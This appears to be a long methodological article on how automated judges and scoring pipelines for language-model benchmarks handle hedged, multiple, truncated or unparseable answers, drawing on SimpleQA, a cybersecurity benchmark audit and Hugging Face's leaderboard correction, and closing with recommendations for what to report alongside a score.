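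SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, has a stricter rubric with three verdicts. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defines a correct response as one that contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. Expressing doubt is allowed, but adding a wrong answer makes the response incorrect, even if the model says it is unsure. A response is "not attempted" if it lacks the reference answer but doesn't contradict it.

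*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts SimpleQA to 1,000 questions and changes how the judge grades a response that gives several answers. If the response settles on one answer as the most likely, the judge grades that one. If it never settles, the judge marks it "not attempted". Both versions of the benchmark are in use, and Inspect Evals includes both in *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*.

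The judge in *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) reports only whether a response contains a factual mistake. "I don't know" contains no mistake about the subject, so it could pass, although the rubric also requires the judge to check whether the response matches the reference answer.

The table applies the first three rubrics to invented responses to the ducks problem, where the reference answer is 18 and the known wrong answer is 26.

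| Response | "Any part" | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| "18, but I'd double-check" | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "Probably 18, possibly 26" | Correct, read literally | Incorrect | Correct |
| "18 or 26" | Correct, read literally | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| "I don't know" | No rule fits | Not attempted | Not attempted |

The second response shows the main advantage of Haas and colleagues' rule. Someone who asks a question may want to know that another answer is possible, but the original SimpleQA rubric penalises a model for mentioning it. The newer rule gives credit for the model's best guess but not for a list of answers.

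Ibrahim and colleagues used software to handle most non-answers before judging. It excluded responses containing phrases such as "I can't", except in a test on disinformation, where refusals counted as correct. A search like this would also exclude "I can't be certain, but it's 18", which answers the question. On medical questions, the software flagged 633 responses from the original Llama-70B but only 50 from the warmer version.

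Some pipelines extract the answer before comparing it with the reference, which can postpone the decision about how to grade a response that gives several answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the benchmark *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), uses an extraction prompt that keeps every answer and separates them with commas. This suits questions with several parts. But the hedged answer "18 or 26" would become "18, 26", which looks the same as a complete answer to a two-part question, so the comparison step needs its own rule for grading lists.

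### What several guesses are worth

Suppose a question has *k* possible answers, only one of them right, and a model guesses at random. If it names *m* different answers, the right one is among them with probability *m*/*k*. An "any part" rule gives it *m*/*k* of a point on average, and a full point if it names every option. A rule that allows only one answer gives it at most 1/*k* of a point on average.

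If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions with ten options each, guessing once on each of the other 40 adds 4 points on average, for a score of 64%. Under a rule that accepts an answer if any part of it is correct, naming three options on each of those 40 adds 12 points on average, for 72%, and naming all ten brings the score to 100%.

Listing several answers also raises a model's expected score when it has partial knowledge. If three candidates have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of being correct, naming the top two scores 0.8 of a point on average under an "any part" rule, compared with 0.5 for naming only the most likely one. A model that habitually mentions alternatives will therefore score higher than an equally knowledgeable one that gives a single answer, even if it hasn't been told the rule.

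Longer responses have more chances to include a right answer, so an "any part" rule might favour them. Ibrahim and colleagues found that error rates fell by 0.32 percentage points for every 100 extra characters, but longer answers may simply be better. Length explained little of their main result, since training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.4 points, or by 7.0 after they controlled for length.

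### How a third verdict changes guessing

When a score counts only correct answers, a guess can raise it but can't lower it. A "not attempted" verdict changes this only if the formula scores a missing answer higher than a wrong one.

Wei and colleagues combine two percentages into an *F-score*: the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect ones and *n* not attempted, it is

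*F* = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

They show that guessing always improves the expected F-score if the guess has a better than even chance of being right, but the formula gives a lower threshold, which is half the current F-score. Turning a non-answer into a guess with probability *q* of being right adds 2*q* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises the score whenever 2*q* is greater than the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains from any guess that is more than 20% likely to be right.

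The alternative is to subtract a penalty of *p* points for each wrong answer and give zero for a non-answer. A guess then raises the expected score only if *q* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*).

| Scoring formula | A guess pays if its chance is above | Blind guess among four options |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions correct | 0% | Pays |
| F-score, currently 40% | 20% | Pays |
| Penalty of 1/3 point | 25% | Breaks even |
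| Penalty of 1 point | 50% | Costs points |
| Penalty of 9 points | 90% | Costs points |

The choice of scoring rule can change how models rank. In Wei and colleagues' 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly and did not attempt the rest. GPT-4o had the higher F-score, 38.4% to 35.0%. Claude would lead if the benchmark deducted more than about 0.38 of a point for each wrong answer.

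How the judge classifies lists also affects the F-score. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and answers the other 20 by listing several answers without committing to one. Its F-score is 50.0% if the lists count as incorrect, as under the original SimpleQA rubric, and 55.6% if they count as not attempted, as under the revised one. Plain accuracy is 50% in both cases.

The prompt should match the scoring formula, because a model that expects a penalty for wrong answers may reasonably decline to answer. When Epoch AI runs *SimpleQA Verified*, it tells models that wrong answers carry no penalty, asks for a single best guess and reports the share of correct answers. Its prompt matches its scoring, but its scores aren't comparable with the F-scores that Haas and colleagues report for the same questions.

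### Noting missing evidence, then giving a nearby figure

A judge may also have to grade a response that admits it lacks the answer and then offers something else. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied this with 100 questions about Korean regional policy, ten of which couldn't be answered from their 245 source reports. They compared MARO, a system of five cooperating model agents, with a simpler system that retrieves passages and answers in a single step.

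One question was about Cheongju's 2024 budget for its on-demand bus service. MARO replied that the reports didn't give the figure, then described the city's general bus subsidies in 2019 and 2020. The simpler system replied only that it couldn't confirm the answer.

Khoeurn and colleagues used a fixed rule based on key phrases and length to sort responses into refusals, hedges and answers. The table gives the counts for the first of three runs.

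| System and questions | Refused | Hedged | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARO, 10 unanswerable | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Simpler system, 10 unanswerable | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| MARO, 90 answerable | 0 | 1 | 89 |
| Simpler system, 90 answerable | 18 | 0 | 72 |

A grader with only two verdicts has to count MARO's nine hedges as either refusals or answers. MARO's refusal rate on unanswerable questions is 90% if they count as refusals, which makes it look cautious and hides the substitute figures, and 0% if they count as answers, which hides the warnings. The old subsidy figures could mislead a policy researcher, but less easily than a response that presented them as the 2024 budget.

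SimpleQA's three verdicts don't fully solve this either, because "not attempted" covers plain refusals, lists of possible answers that don't choose one, and some responses that give other information instead. The best categories depend on which mistakes matter to the reader.

The hedges also affected the comparison of the two systems' correctness. On a scale from 0 to 2, MARO led by 0.14 on the answerable questions. Over all 100 questions, the lead fell to 0.06 because the simpler system's refusals received full marks on the unanswerable ones, and the confidence interval included zero. The refusal rates are rough because only ten questions were unanswerable, and nobody checked by hand how the rule separated hedges from answers.

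### When the judge sees more than the answer

Khoeurn and colleagues also tested whether a record of the system's work changes the judge's score. They gave the judge the same 100 MARO answers twice, once with the full record of MARO's steps and once without the part in which an agent checked the answers' claims. That agent never changed the answers, so the graded text was identical.

The judge gave 95 answers the same correctness score both times. The other five all scored higher with the full record, four by one point and one by two. This shows that the same answer can get different grades, but it is only moderate evidence that the extra record raises scores, because five random differences would all go in the same direction about one time in 16.

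In another test, the judge regraded both systems from their answers alone, without the record, and MARO's 0.06-point lead became a 0.01-point deficit. That test also removed the systems' lists of sources and ran the judge on a different server, so the missing record may not explain the change.

Showing the judge the reasoning makes more sense when the benchmark also measures the reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested three judges meant to approve a maths solution only if its reasoning is sound. They made altered copies of 720 correct solutions and measured how often the judges accepted each kind of copy.

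| Solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One wrong number in the reasoning | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Wrong final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

The solutions in which only the final answer is wrong contradict themselves, because their reasoning still supports the right answer. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most of these. Both judges accepted more solutions when the wrong number also replaced the right one throughout the reasoning, even though this added errors. They seem to have done so because the reasoning then agreed with the answer.

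None of the judges reliably noticed a wrong number in the middle of the reasoning. The researchers didn't check by hand whether each altered number mattered to later steps, so some of these errors may be closer to slips than to broken reasoning. Even so, these judges' approval is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

If a benchmark grades only final answers, it is safer to withhold the reasoning trace from the judge. The judge should still be given the whole reply, since a hedge or a second candidate answer may come before the last line.

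### Judges that nearly always give the same verdict

Two judges can apply the same rubric very differently. Jo and colleagues gave SimpleQA's grading prompt to five open models and had each grade the same answers to TriviaQA questions. The table shows the scores for three of the models that wrote the answers.

| Judge | Qwen3-32B's answers | Qwen3-14B's answers | R1-Llama-8B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
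| Qwen3-32B | 3.1% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% | 56.4% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.4% | 56.3% | 18.2% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 47.6% | 54.8% | 17.7% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 93.9% | 92.3% | 93.1% |

Qwen3-32B marked almost every answer wrong, while R1-Llama-8B marked almost every answer right. Jo and colleagues checked 100 answers by hand and found that Qwen3-32B had rejected correct ones. xVerify, a specialised grading model, also tended to reject everything and gave four of the five answering models a score of exactly 0%.

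R1-Llama-8B came last of the five answering models under the three judges in the middle of the table, but second when it judged its own answers. This isn't necessarily favouritism, since it graded every other model almost as leniently.

Jo and colleagues attribute the extreme scores to bias in the judge models. But Qwen3-32B is the largest of the five, and two smaller models from the same family gave plausible scores with the same prompt. The prompt requires a single-letter verdict, so a formatting or parsing fault is another possible explanation. Either way, an evaluator could catch the problem by testing the judge on a few plainly right and a few plainly wrong answers.

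The three judges in the middle agree to within about two points in each column, so the experiment doesn't show that judge models are generally unreliable. But their agreement doesn't prove they are right, because they could all make the same mistakes.

### Judges run out of tokens too

A judge that reasons before its verdict also has a token limit. If it reaches that limit before giving a verdict, the software may record no verdict or extract something from the unfinished reasoning that looks like one.

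Rashid and Kellis ran into the second problem with a judge that matched maths problems rather than grading answers. It read one problem and chose which of ten others needed the same technique. When GLM-5.2 had to reason step by step and finish with the number of its choice, it hit the limit in 63.3% of 2,000 responses, yet the software still parsed a choice from those responses. The prompt told it to discuss all ten candidates in turn, so an unfinished response could easily contain a number that wasn't its choice. Rashid and Kellis excluded the whole condition because being able to parse a response didn't mean it was finished.

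Shorter verdicts avoid much of this. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to return only a number, hit the limit in 0.1% to 0.9% of its responses. But a judge that answers immediately can't work through a difficult comparison, so the evaluator has to check whether its accuracy drops.

Taşaltı and colleagues dealt with missing verdicts when they audited a metric that compares two numbers for each model. The first is the share of problems on which at least one of 64 attempts reaches the right answer. The second also requires a judge to approve the reasoning in at least one of the correct attempts. The judge assesses each solution three times, and approvals must outnumber rejections. A judgment that runs out of tokens counts as neither, so a solution can go unapproved even though the judge never rejected it.

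Gemma 4 hit its 16,384-token limit on 33% to 54% of its judgments of Qwen3.5's solutions to competition problems. On solutions written with reasoning switched on, requiring Gemma 4's approval lowered the score by an average of 5.7 points, compared with 1.4 points when Qwen3.6 was the judge.

Taşaltı and colleagues recalculated the score with every unfinished judgment counted as an approval, to see how much of the 5.7-point gap could come from truncation. This removed 92.7% of the gap and left about 0.4 points. The 92.7% is an upper bound on truncation's share of the gap, because some of the unfinished judgments would have ended in rejection. The same worst-case reasoning gives bounds for unanswered items, but here it is applied to the judge instead of the model under test.

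The judge may also have to grade a truncated response. In one of Rashid and Kellis's conditions, the main grader gave credit for two of 64 truncated maths answers because the right value appeared before the cutoff. A rubric should specify whether such answers count.

### Testing a judge on difficult responses

Evaluators usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a random sample. Ibrahim and colleagues did this with 235 responses from their main tests. The judge agreed with one human rater on 90.2% of them and with the other on 86.0%, while the two raters agreed with each other on 95.7%. Because the judge and both raters applied the same rubric, the comparison tests how well the judge followed the "any part" rule, but not whether the rule gives credit to the right responses.

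A random sample may also contain very few difficult responses. Conflicting answers made up 2.3% of the responses that Molfese and colleagues labelled. At that rate, a sample of 235 would contain about five, and a judge that got all five wrong could still agree with people on nearly 98% of the sample.

High overall agreement can hide failure on one type of response. In the Korean study, the judge's correctness scores matched human scores 65.6% of the time, more often than people matched each other (50.8%). But the judge matched people in only 45 of 80 cases on whether a response had properly declined to answer an unanswerable question, while the fixed rule based on phrases and length matched them in 67.

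Checking equal numbers of each verdict helps with rare categories. Wei and colleagues read 100 responses that SimpleQA's judge had marked correct, 100 incorrect and 100 not attempted, and disagreed with only two verdicts. In a separate check, with less favourable results, a person answered 1,000 of the questions. The judge marked 56 of those answers wrong, but the researchers found that 15 of the 56 were right. They didn't report results for lists or hedges separately in either check.

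To find responses that were hard to grade, Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA judge grade each response ten times with a setting that made its output very random. They then read the responses whose grades varied most, which included hedges, partial refusals and right answers with extra information. This is an efficient way to find unclear cases, but it would miss responses that the judge grades wrongly every time.

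To test a judge on hedges and lists, an evaluator needs human-labelled examples of both, as well as of contradictions, refusals, substitute answers and truncated responses. The labellers should first agree on how to score each type. About 100 examples of one type are enough to estimate the judge's accuracy on it to within ten percentage points. If real examples are scarce, the evaluator can make them from clear responses, for instance by adding a wrong answer to a right one. The evaluator should report results separately for each type, because a judge that accepts every list and rejects every hedged answer could look accurate on average.

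## What audits of released benchmarks found, and what to report with a score

Running a published benchmark means building a working pipeline from its paper, data and code, which can contradict one another or leave out a setting that changes the score. Berriche and colleagues measured how often this happens in cybersecurity. Their audit covers eight benchmarks with 48,662 questions, and ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma-4, Qwen3.6 and four models specialised for security work.

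They reconstructed each pipeline twice, once from the documentation and once from the released code, and compared the two versions on nine settings: the prompt, chat formatting, decoding settings (which control how randomly the model picks tokens), token limit, stop sequences, extraction rule, scoring rule, denominator rule and averaging method. When neither the documentation nor the code specified a detail, they made a choice and recorded it.

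The auditors checked every benchmark for 15 kinds of fault and found at least two in each. To measure how much a setting mattered, they changed only that setting where they could, and either re-scored stored responses or generated new ones. Where they couldn't isolate a fault, they compared the affected model with the median of the unaffected models, which is weaker evidence because models differ in ability.

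### Pipelines that lost the answer

RedSage-Bench is a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions about security. Its code stops a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes a line break near the start of its reasoning trace, so its responses contained no answer and it scored 0.0%. Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, raised the token limit from 100 to 2,048 and stripped the trace before extracting the answer. Together, these changes raised the score to 85.9%. Many of the traces would probably have been cut off at 100 tokens even without the stop sequence.

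Another benchmark, SecEval, limits responses to five tokens, which is enough for an answer letter. But the service that Berriche and colleagues used for GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The software stored the error messages as responses, and the extraction rule found enough correct letters in them for a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

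CyberMetric's prompt was faulty. It asked for answers in the form "ANSWER: X", and Gemma-4 copied the literal X on 404 of 500 questions, much as Mistral-Large copied the faulty example on the Taiwanese leaderboard. Gemma-4 scored 4.0% with this prompt and 95.2% under the repaired pipeline. Foundation-Sec, one of the specialised models, returned nothing on 490 questions with the original prompt.

The released code for CTI-Bench, a benchmark on cyber threats, excludes unparseable responses from the denominator, which gave Gemma-4 a score of 100.0% on one task. The task gives the model a description of a software flaw and asks for the identifier of the weakness behind it. The extraction rule found an identifier in only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses, and both were right. If the unparseable responses counted as wrong, the score would be 0.2%.

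Gemma-4 therefore comes first of the ten models, with 100%, when unparseable responses are excluded, and last when they are counted as wrong. Neither rank reflects its ability well, because many of its responses were empty or repeated the same number over and over. With a new prompt, settings and extraction method, it scored 70.9% and came fifth. Counting unparseable responses as wrong prevents the absurd 100%, but it doesn't fix a pipeline that fails to get answers out of a model.

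### Two places to look for one answer

In another CTI-Bench task, the model rates how severe a flaw is with a string of codes called a vector. The prompt requires the vector on the last line, but the released code takes the last vector anywhere in the response. AthenaBench, which has a similar task, checks only the final line. Berriche and colleagues applied both rules to the same responses to the CTI-Bench task.

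The rules disagreed on 30.4% of the 7,142 responses in which at least one of them found a vector, or 21.7% of all 10,000. They never disagreed on responses from GPT-5.4 and did so only once for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they disagreed on more than 40% of all responses from Qwen3.6, Llama-3.3, GPT-OSS-20B and Primus-Merged, a specialised model with 8 billion parameters. In one response, Primus-Merged gave the correct vector and then continued with unrelated text about a course unit. The final-line rule found no vector, while the other rule marked the response correct.

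RedSage-Bench's code calculates three scores from the same responses and doesn't mark any of them as the main score. Exact match requires the response to be only the correct letter, prefix match requires it to begin with that letter, and the third score uses a text pattern. Primus-Merged scored 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match because it often gave the letter and then kept writing.

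### Typical effects and extreme ones

The largest effects come from the worst-affected model, so they are a poor guide to the effects on most models. The table lists them beside the medians, in percentage points. Berriche and colleagues report all the medians except the one for decoding, which is calculated from their results for each model.

| Change | Largest effect | Median effect |
|---|---|---|
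| Exact match or prefix match, RedSage-Bench | 79.7 | 1.3 |
| Excluding or penalising unparseable vectors, AthenaBench | 85.4 | 55.9 |
| Letter probabilities or written answers, RedSage-Bench | 40.9 | 2.8 |
| Style of prompt, one AthenaBench task | 40 | 7 |
| Decoding settings, CyberMetric | 40.0 | 1.9 |

The choice between exact and prefix match can change a model's score greatly, even though the median change was 1.3 points. Six models' scores moved by less than two points, and the other four moved by 24.5, 43.5, 75.2 and 79.7. Few changes fell near the middle because a model either followed the format or didn't. An evaluator who tested the two rules only on GPT-5.4, whose score was the same under both, would have missed the problem.

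The rule for unparseable vectors, by contrast, changed most models' scores a lot. Nine of the ten models had unparseable vectors, which the released code excluded. Berriche and colleagues kept these items and gave them the largest possible error. A milder penalty would have produced smaller drops in score.

### How far the rankings moved

Berriche and colleagues then built one standard pipeline and ran every model through it. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. Across all 80 pairs of model and benchmark (ten models on eight benchmarks), 35 showed a move of at least three places. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, each of these 35 moves kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples, so the choice of questions explains little of the reordering.

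They name GPT-5.4 as the one exception, but their table of rank changes fits the SecEval scores only if GPT-5.4 starts with its repaired score of 81.4%. If it started with the 0.3% that the released pipeline produced, it would have risen from last place to first, so all ten models would have moved at least three places on at least one benchmark.

The correlation between old and new rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation, was between 0.42 and 0.73 on six of the benchmarks. It was 0.03 on SecEval and −0.47 on MMLU-CS, the computer-security part of MMLU. The MMLU-CS result deserves less weight because the test has only 100 questions and the "original" ranking comes from written answers, while the official MMLU method uses the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters.

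The standard pipeline changed nearly everything at once, including the prompts, decoding and extraction. To separate the effects of these changes, Berriche and colleagues first applied the same text pattern to the old and new responses, so that only the responses differed. They then kept the new responses and replaced the pattern with a judge model, so that only the extraction and scoring differed. A lower number in the table means the change reordered the models more.

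| Benchmark | New responses, same pattern | Same responses, judge instead of pattern |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| SecEval | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| SECURE | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| CTI-Bench | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| AthenaBench | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| CyberMetric | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| RedSage-Bench | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| SecBench | 0.38 | 0.61 |

New prompts and generation settings reordered the models more than replacing the extraction pattern with a judge did on five of the eight benchmarks. The difference was largest on AthenaBench, where the judge barely changed the order. The judge had the larger effect on SECURE and CyberMetric, and the two effects were about equal on MMLU-CS.

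The last column compares a general pattern with a judge, so it doesn't test the benchmarks' own extraction rules. Berriche and colleagues also compared each benchmark's own scoring with the general pattern on the old responses. The correlation was between 0.78 and 0.95 on seven benchmarks but only 0.53 on CTI-Bench. So replacing CTI-Bench's original rules reordered the models about as much as generating new responses did.

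The audit covers only cybersecurity, where many answers are codes that software can check, and Berriche and colleagues didn't test whether the same faults occur elsewhere. They ran the standard pipeline once, so they can't say how much the scores would vary between runs. They also present its settings as defensible rather than correct, and four of them could reasonably have been different: the extraction method, the denominator rule, partial credit, and the use of written answers instead of letter probabilities.

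The judge was GPT-5.4, which was also one of the models under test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the other nine models' responses, most of which were easy to grade, and agreed on 99.6% of verdicts. Human labels matched GPT-5.4's verdict on 94.2% of 120 responses chosen because they were hard to grade, which is a good result for difficult cases.

### A leaderboard that changed its rule

Faults like these also affect public leaderboards. The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the AI company Hugging Face, ranked thousands of open models. Its mathematics test had 1,324 hard competition problems, and models had to write "Final answer is" before the answer and "I hope it is correct" after it. Software then converted the answer into a mathematical expression and compared it with the reference answer.

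Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) found faults in all three steps of the leaderboard's grading, which were extracting the answer, converting it and comparing it with the reference answer. The software missed answers that models had put in a box or introduced with unexpected wording. It failed to convert some intervals, matrices and percentages. It also marked 0.333333 wrong when the reference answer was 1/3.

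In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the old code with a new checker, Math-Verify, and re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models. On average, models received credit for 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and nearly tripled for DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in a box. The top 20 on the mathematics test changed completely. The first four places on the overall leaderboard stayed the same because mathematics was only one of its tests. Some models further down rose by 200 places or more.

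The old rule was the same for every model, but it lowered some model families' scores far more than others' because of how they wrote their answers, so the comparison wasn't fair.

The new scores are more believable, since the examples include many plainly correct answers that the old code had rejected. But Hugging Face doesn't report how often the new checker agrees with people, or how many answers the old code accepted and the new one rejects. One of its examples lists 4 as the answer extracted from a box that contains 41, though this may be a typo.

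An earlier fault on the same leaderboard shows why evaluators should store responses. In *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset* (MaziyarPanahi), a user asked why the leaderboard showed a much higher mathematics score for a Llama model than the model's detailed results did. A member of the leaderboard team replied that they had fixed a parsing fault and updated the scores, but might not have updated the detailed files at the same time. The team hadn't needed to rerun the models, because the responses were the same and only the extraction and averaging had changed. But without a version number on each score, users couldn't tell that the two figures came from different scoring rules.

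In *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a forum user ran a small mathematics model through the latest version of the LM Evaluation Harness and got different scores from the leaderboard's. The user asked for the exact code version and command.

### How much the documentation leaves out

The cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues checked nine settings in each of eight benchmarks, 72 in total. The documentation didn't specify 36 of them and contradicted the released code on another 8, leaving 28 that they could reproduce from the documentation alone. That count may be too high, because they treat SECURE's extraction and scoring rules as matching its code but record elsewhere that SECURE was released without an extractor or a scorer.

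The gaps were common in the settings that determine how missing answers are handled. None of the eight benchmarks documented its stop sequences. MMLU-CS was the only one that documented its denominator rule, and the only one whose documented token limit matched the code. Extraction rules were documented more often, by six of the eight.

Released code can fill some of these gaps, as it did for RedSage-Bench's line-break rule, but it can't resolve a contradiction between the paper and the code. CyberMetric's paper describes random sampling, while its script sets no decoding options and falls back on defaults. Anyone reproducing the published method has to guess which settings produced the published results. Primus-Merged scored 17.2% with the least random setting and 57.2% with the paper's settings.

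### What to publish with a score

Verma lists what an evaluator should report, as do Berriche and colleagues. The lists overlap, but Verma gives more attention to length and to responses with several answers, while Berriche and colleagues ask for the share of invalid responses. Together the lists cover seven items that determine how a benchmark treats an unclear or missing answer.

| Item | Fault it would help readers find |
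|---|---|
| Exact extraction rule and its version | Two scores that come from different parsers |
| Token limit and stop sequences | The line break that cut off Qwen3.6 |
| Truncation rate | A limit that is too low for the task |
| Unparseable rate | Gemma-4's 998 missing answers |
| Denominator rule | A score of 100.0% on two answers |
| Treatment of several answers | Credit for "18 or 26" |
| Stored raw outputs | Letters taken from GPT-5.4's error messages |

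Verma would add the typical and longest response lengths, the rules for normalising numbers, and a record for each item with the extracted answer, the verdict and the reason for any failure. When a rule or model changes, evaluators should also count how many answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, because these changes can cancel out in the average. Verma advises recording the settings before the run starts, since an evaluator who reconstructs them later may miss the one that changed the score.

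Berriche and colleagues propose a "pipeline card" for each task, because tasks within one benchmark can have different rules. Each card would have one version for people and one that software can read. The card would describe the method, and a separate record for each run would give the model, the date and the results. Software could then block comparisons between scores whose cards don't match.

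A shared format would make this easier. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format and a community repository for evaluation results. The cybersecurity audit's software can send its scores and pipeline settings to that repository, leaving out the questions and individual responses.

NAAIMES, a network of official AI measurement bodies from nine countries and the European Union, has also published guidance. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to apply the same scoring criteria and graders to every model and to check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. It asks them to document any changes they make to the method during the evaluation, the reasons for those changes and their effect on the results. The guidance notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires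 evaluations to be reproducible.

It builds on voluntary draft practices for benchmark evaluations from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### A sample reporting line

All seven items fit into a short paragraph. The model, benchmark and numbers in this one are invented:

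> Model M scored 80.4% (402/500) in one run of Benchmark Q, version 2.1, with unparseable responses counted as wrong, and 85.2% (402/472) with them excluded. The token limit was 32,768, including reasoning, and there were no stop sequences. Of the 30 truncated responses (6.0%), 8 contained an extracted answer, and 5 of those were correct. Of the 28 unparseable responses (5.6%), 22 were truncated and 6 finished. Extraction followed rule 1.3, which removes the reasoning trace and takes the last "ANSWER:" line. An unclosed trace counts as an empty reply. Three responses gave several answers on that line and were marked wrong. There were no retries or second pass. A hand check found 98 of 100 verdicts correct. The prompt, settings, code and raw outputs are in release 4.

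Readers can use these counts to apply other scoring rules. If truncated responses should never earn credit, subtracting the five that were marked correct gives 397 out of 500, or 79.4%. Counting all 28 unparseable responses as correct gives 86.0%, the highest score the model could have reached. Because the counts separate truncated responses from finished ones, readers can also see that a higher token limit might help with 22 of the missing answers, while the other six need a better prompt or extraction rule.

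A leaderboard with 100 models could state the shared settings once and give each model a row with its two scores, truncation rate and unparseable rate. Each model needs its own rates. Wang and colleagues reported their extraction rate and the result of their hand check in only two sentences, but readers can't tell from one overall rate of 99.9% whether the few failures came mostly from one system.

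### Cost and leaked questions

Most of this takes little extra computing or storage. Verma points out that recording a setting takes almost no computing time, whereas forcing a system to run in an exactly repeatable way can slow it down. Calculating the second score takes one more division. The raw text of 500 responses of 20,000 tokens each takes up roughly 40 megabytes.

Checking the extraction takes more work. The cybersecurity audit needed 486,620 calls to its judge model, and people had to read the difficult cases. NAAIMES acknowledges that outside evaluators often have limited resources and must balance thoroughness against cost. A small team could reasonably label 100 responses by hand and skip the second judge. Leaving out the truncation rate would be harder to justify, since the software already records why each response stopped.

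A more serious drawback of publishing raw outputs is that a developer could train a later model on them, deliberately or not, since responses often repeat the question and work through to the answer. The model would then score higher without being any more capable. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. NIST's new programme goes further by testing models on hidden data in a closed environment, starting with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*).

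This is a good reason to restrict access to the outputs, but not to delete them. An evaluator can keep the files private, let an outside auditor read them, and publish the rest of the sample line, which reveals nothing about individual questions. Verma also recommends recording a hash of the raw outputs, which is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. If the evaluator publishes the hash with the score, an auditor can later confirm that the files haven't changed.

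If a provider withholds the reasoning trace, the record should include that fact, because nobody will be able to re-score an answer that appeared only in the trace.

### Choosing a rule after seeing the results

When a benchmark publishes scores under two rules, a company can advertise whichever is higher. On RedSage-Bench, GPT-5.4 scores 90.7% under both exact match and prefix match, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 90.5% under exact match and 91.3% under prefix match. The benchmark doesn't name a main score, so either company could truthfully say that its model came out ahead.

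The usual remedy is to name the main grading rule before the run and label the other score as a check. That doesn't help if the main rule turns out to be faulty. If Hugging Face had promised never to change its rule, it could not have corrected its leaderboard, and 3,751 models would have kept unreliable scores.

Corrections can be biased too, because people tend to look for faults when a score seems too low. Hugging Face first noticed the problem while examining Qwen models, whose scores were far below those their developers had reported. A fault that raised a favoured model's score might have gone unnoticed for longer. Evaluators can limit this bias by reading a random sample of both the responses marked right and those marked wrong. After any correction, they should re-score every model, keep the old scores visible and explain the change. Hugging Face did well to re-score every model,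 since correcting only Qwen's scores would have made the comparison with other models worse.

### Would one common rule be better?

Few readers will study a paragraph of settings for each model. A common scoring rule would give them numbers they can compare directly and stop developers from choosing a rule that favours their own model. NAAIMES supports a common rule for scoring but is more flexible about prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may fail to show what another can do.

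The drawback is that a mistake in a shared rule affects every score. For months, for example, Hugging Face's old parser treated boxed answers as missing. If the shared rule relies on a judge model hosted by a company, the company can also change or withdraw the model. Later scores might then not be comparable with earlier ones, even if the written rule stayed the same.

A common rule also can't determine what a benchmark is meant to test. Berriche and colleagues could ignore formatting because none of their eight benchmarks was designed to test it, but a benchmark of format compliance would need a stricter rule. They also had to decide whether their standard pipeline would give partial credit when a model blames a cyberattack on a group related to the real attacker. This choice alone changed Qwen3.6's score from 32.0% to 62.0% under CTI-Bench's two released rules.

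For a single leaderboard, a common grading rule seems clearly better than letting each developer choose. The leaderboard still needs to disclose the rule and each model's rate of unparseable responses, because that rate is often the first sign that the rule works badly for some models. Comparing scores between papers is harder because researchers have already published results under many different rules and won't rerun most of them. If they kept the models' responses, anyone with access could apply a common rule later.
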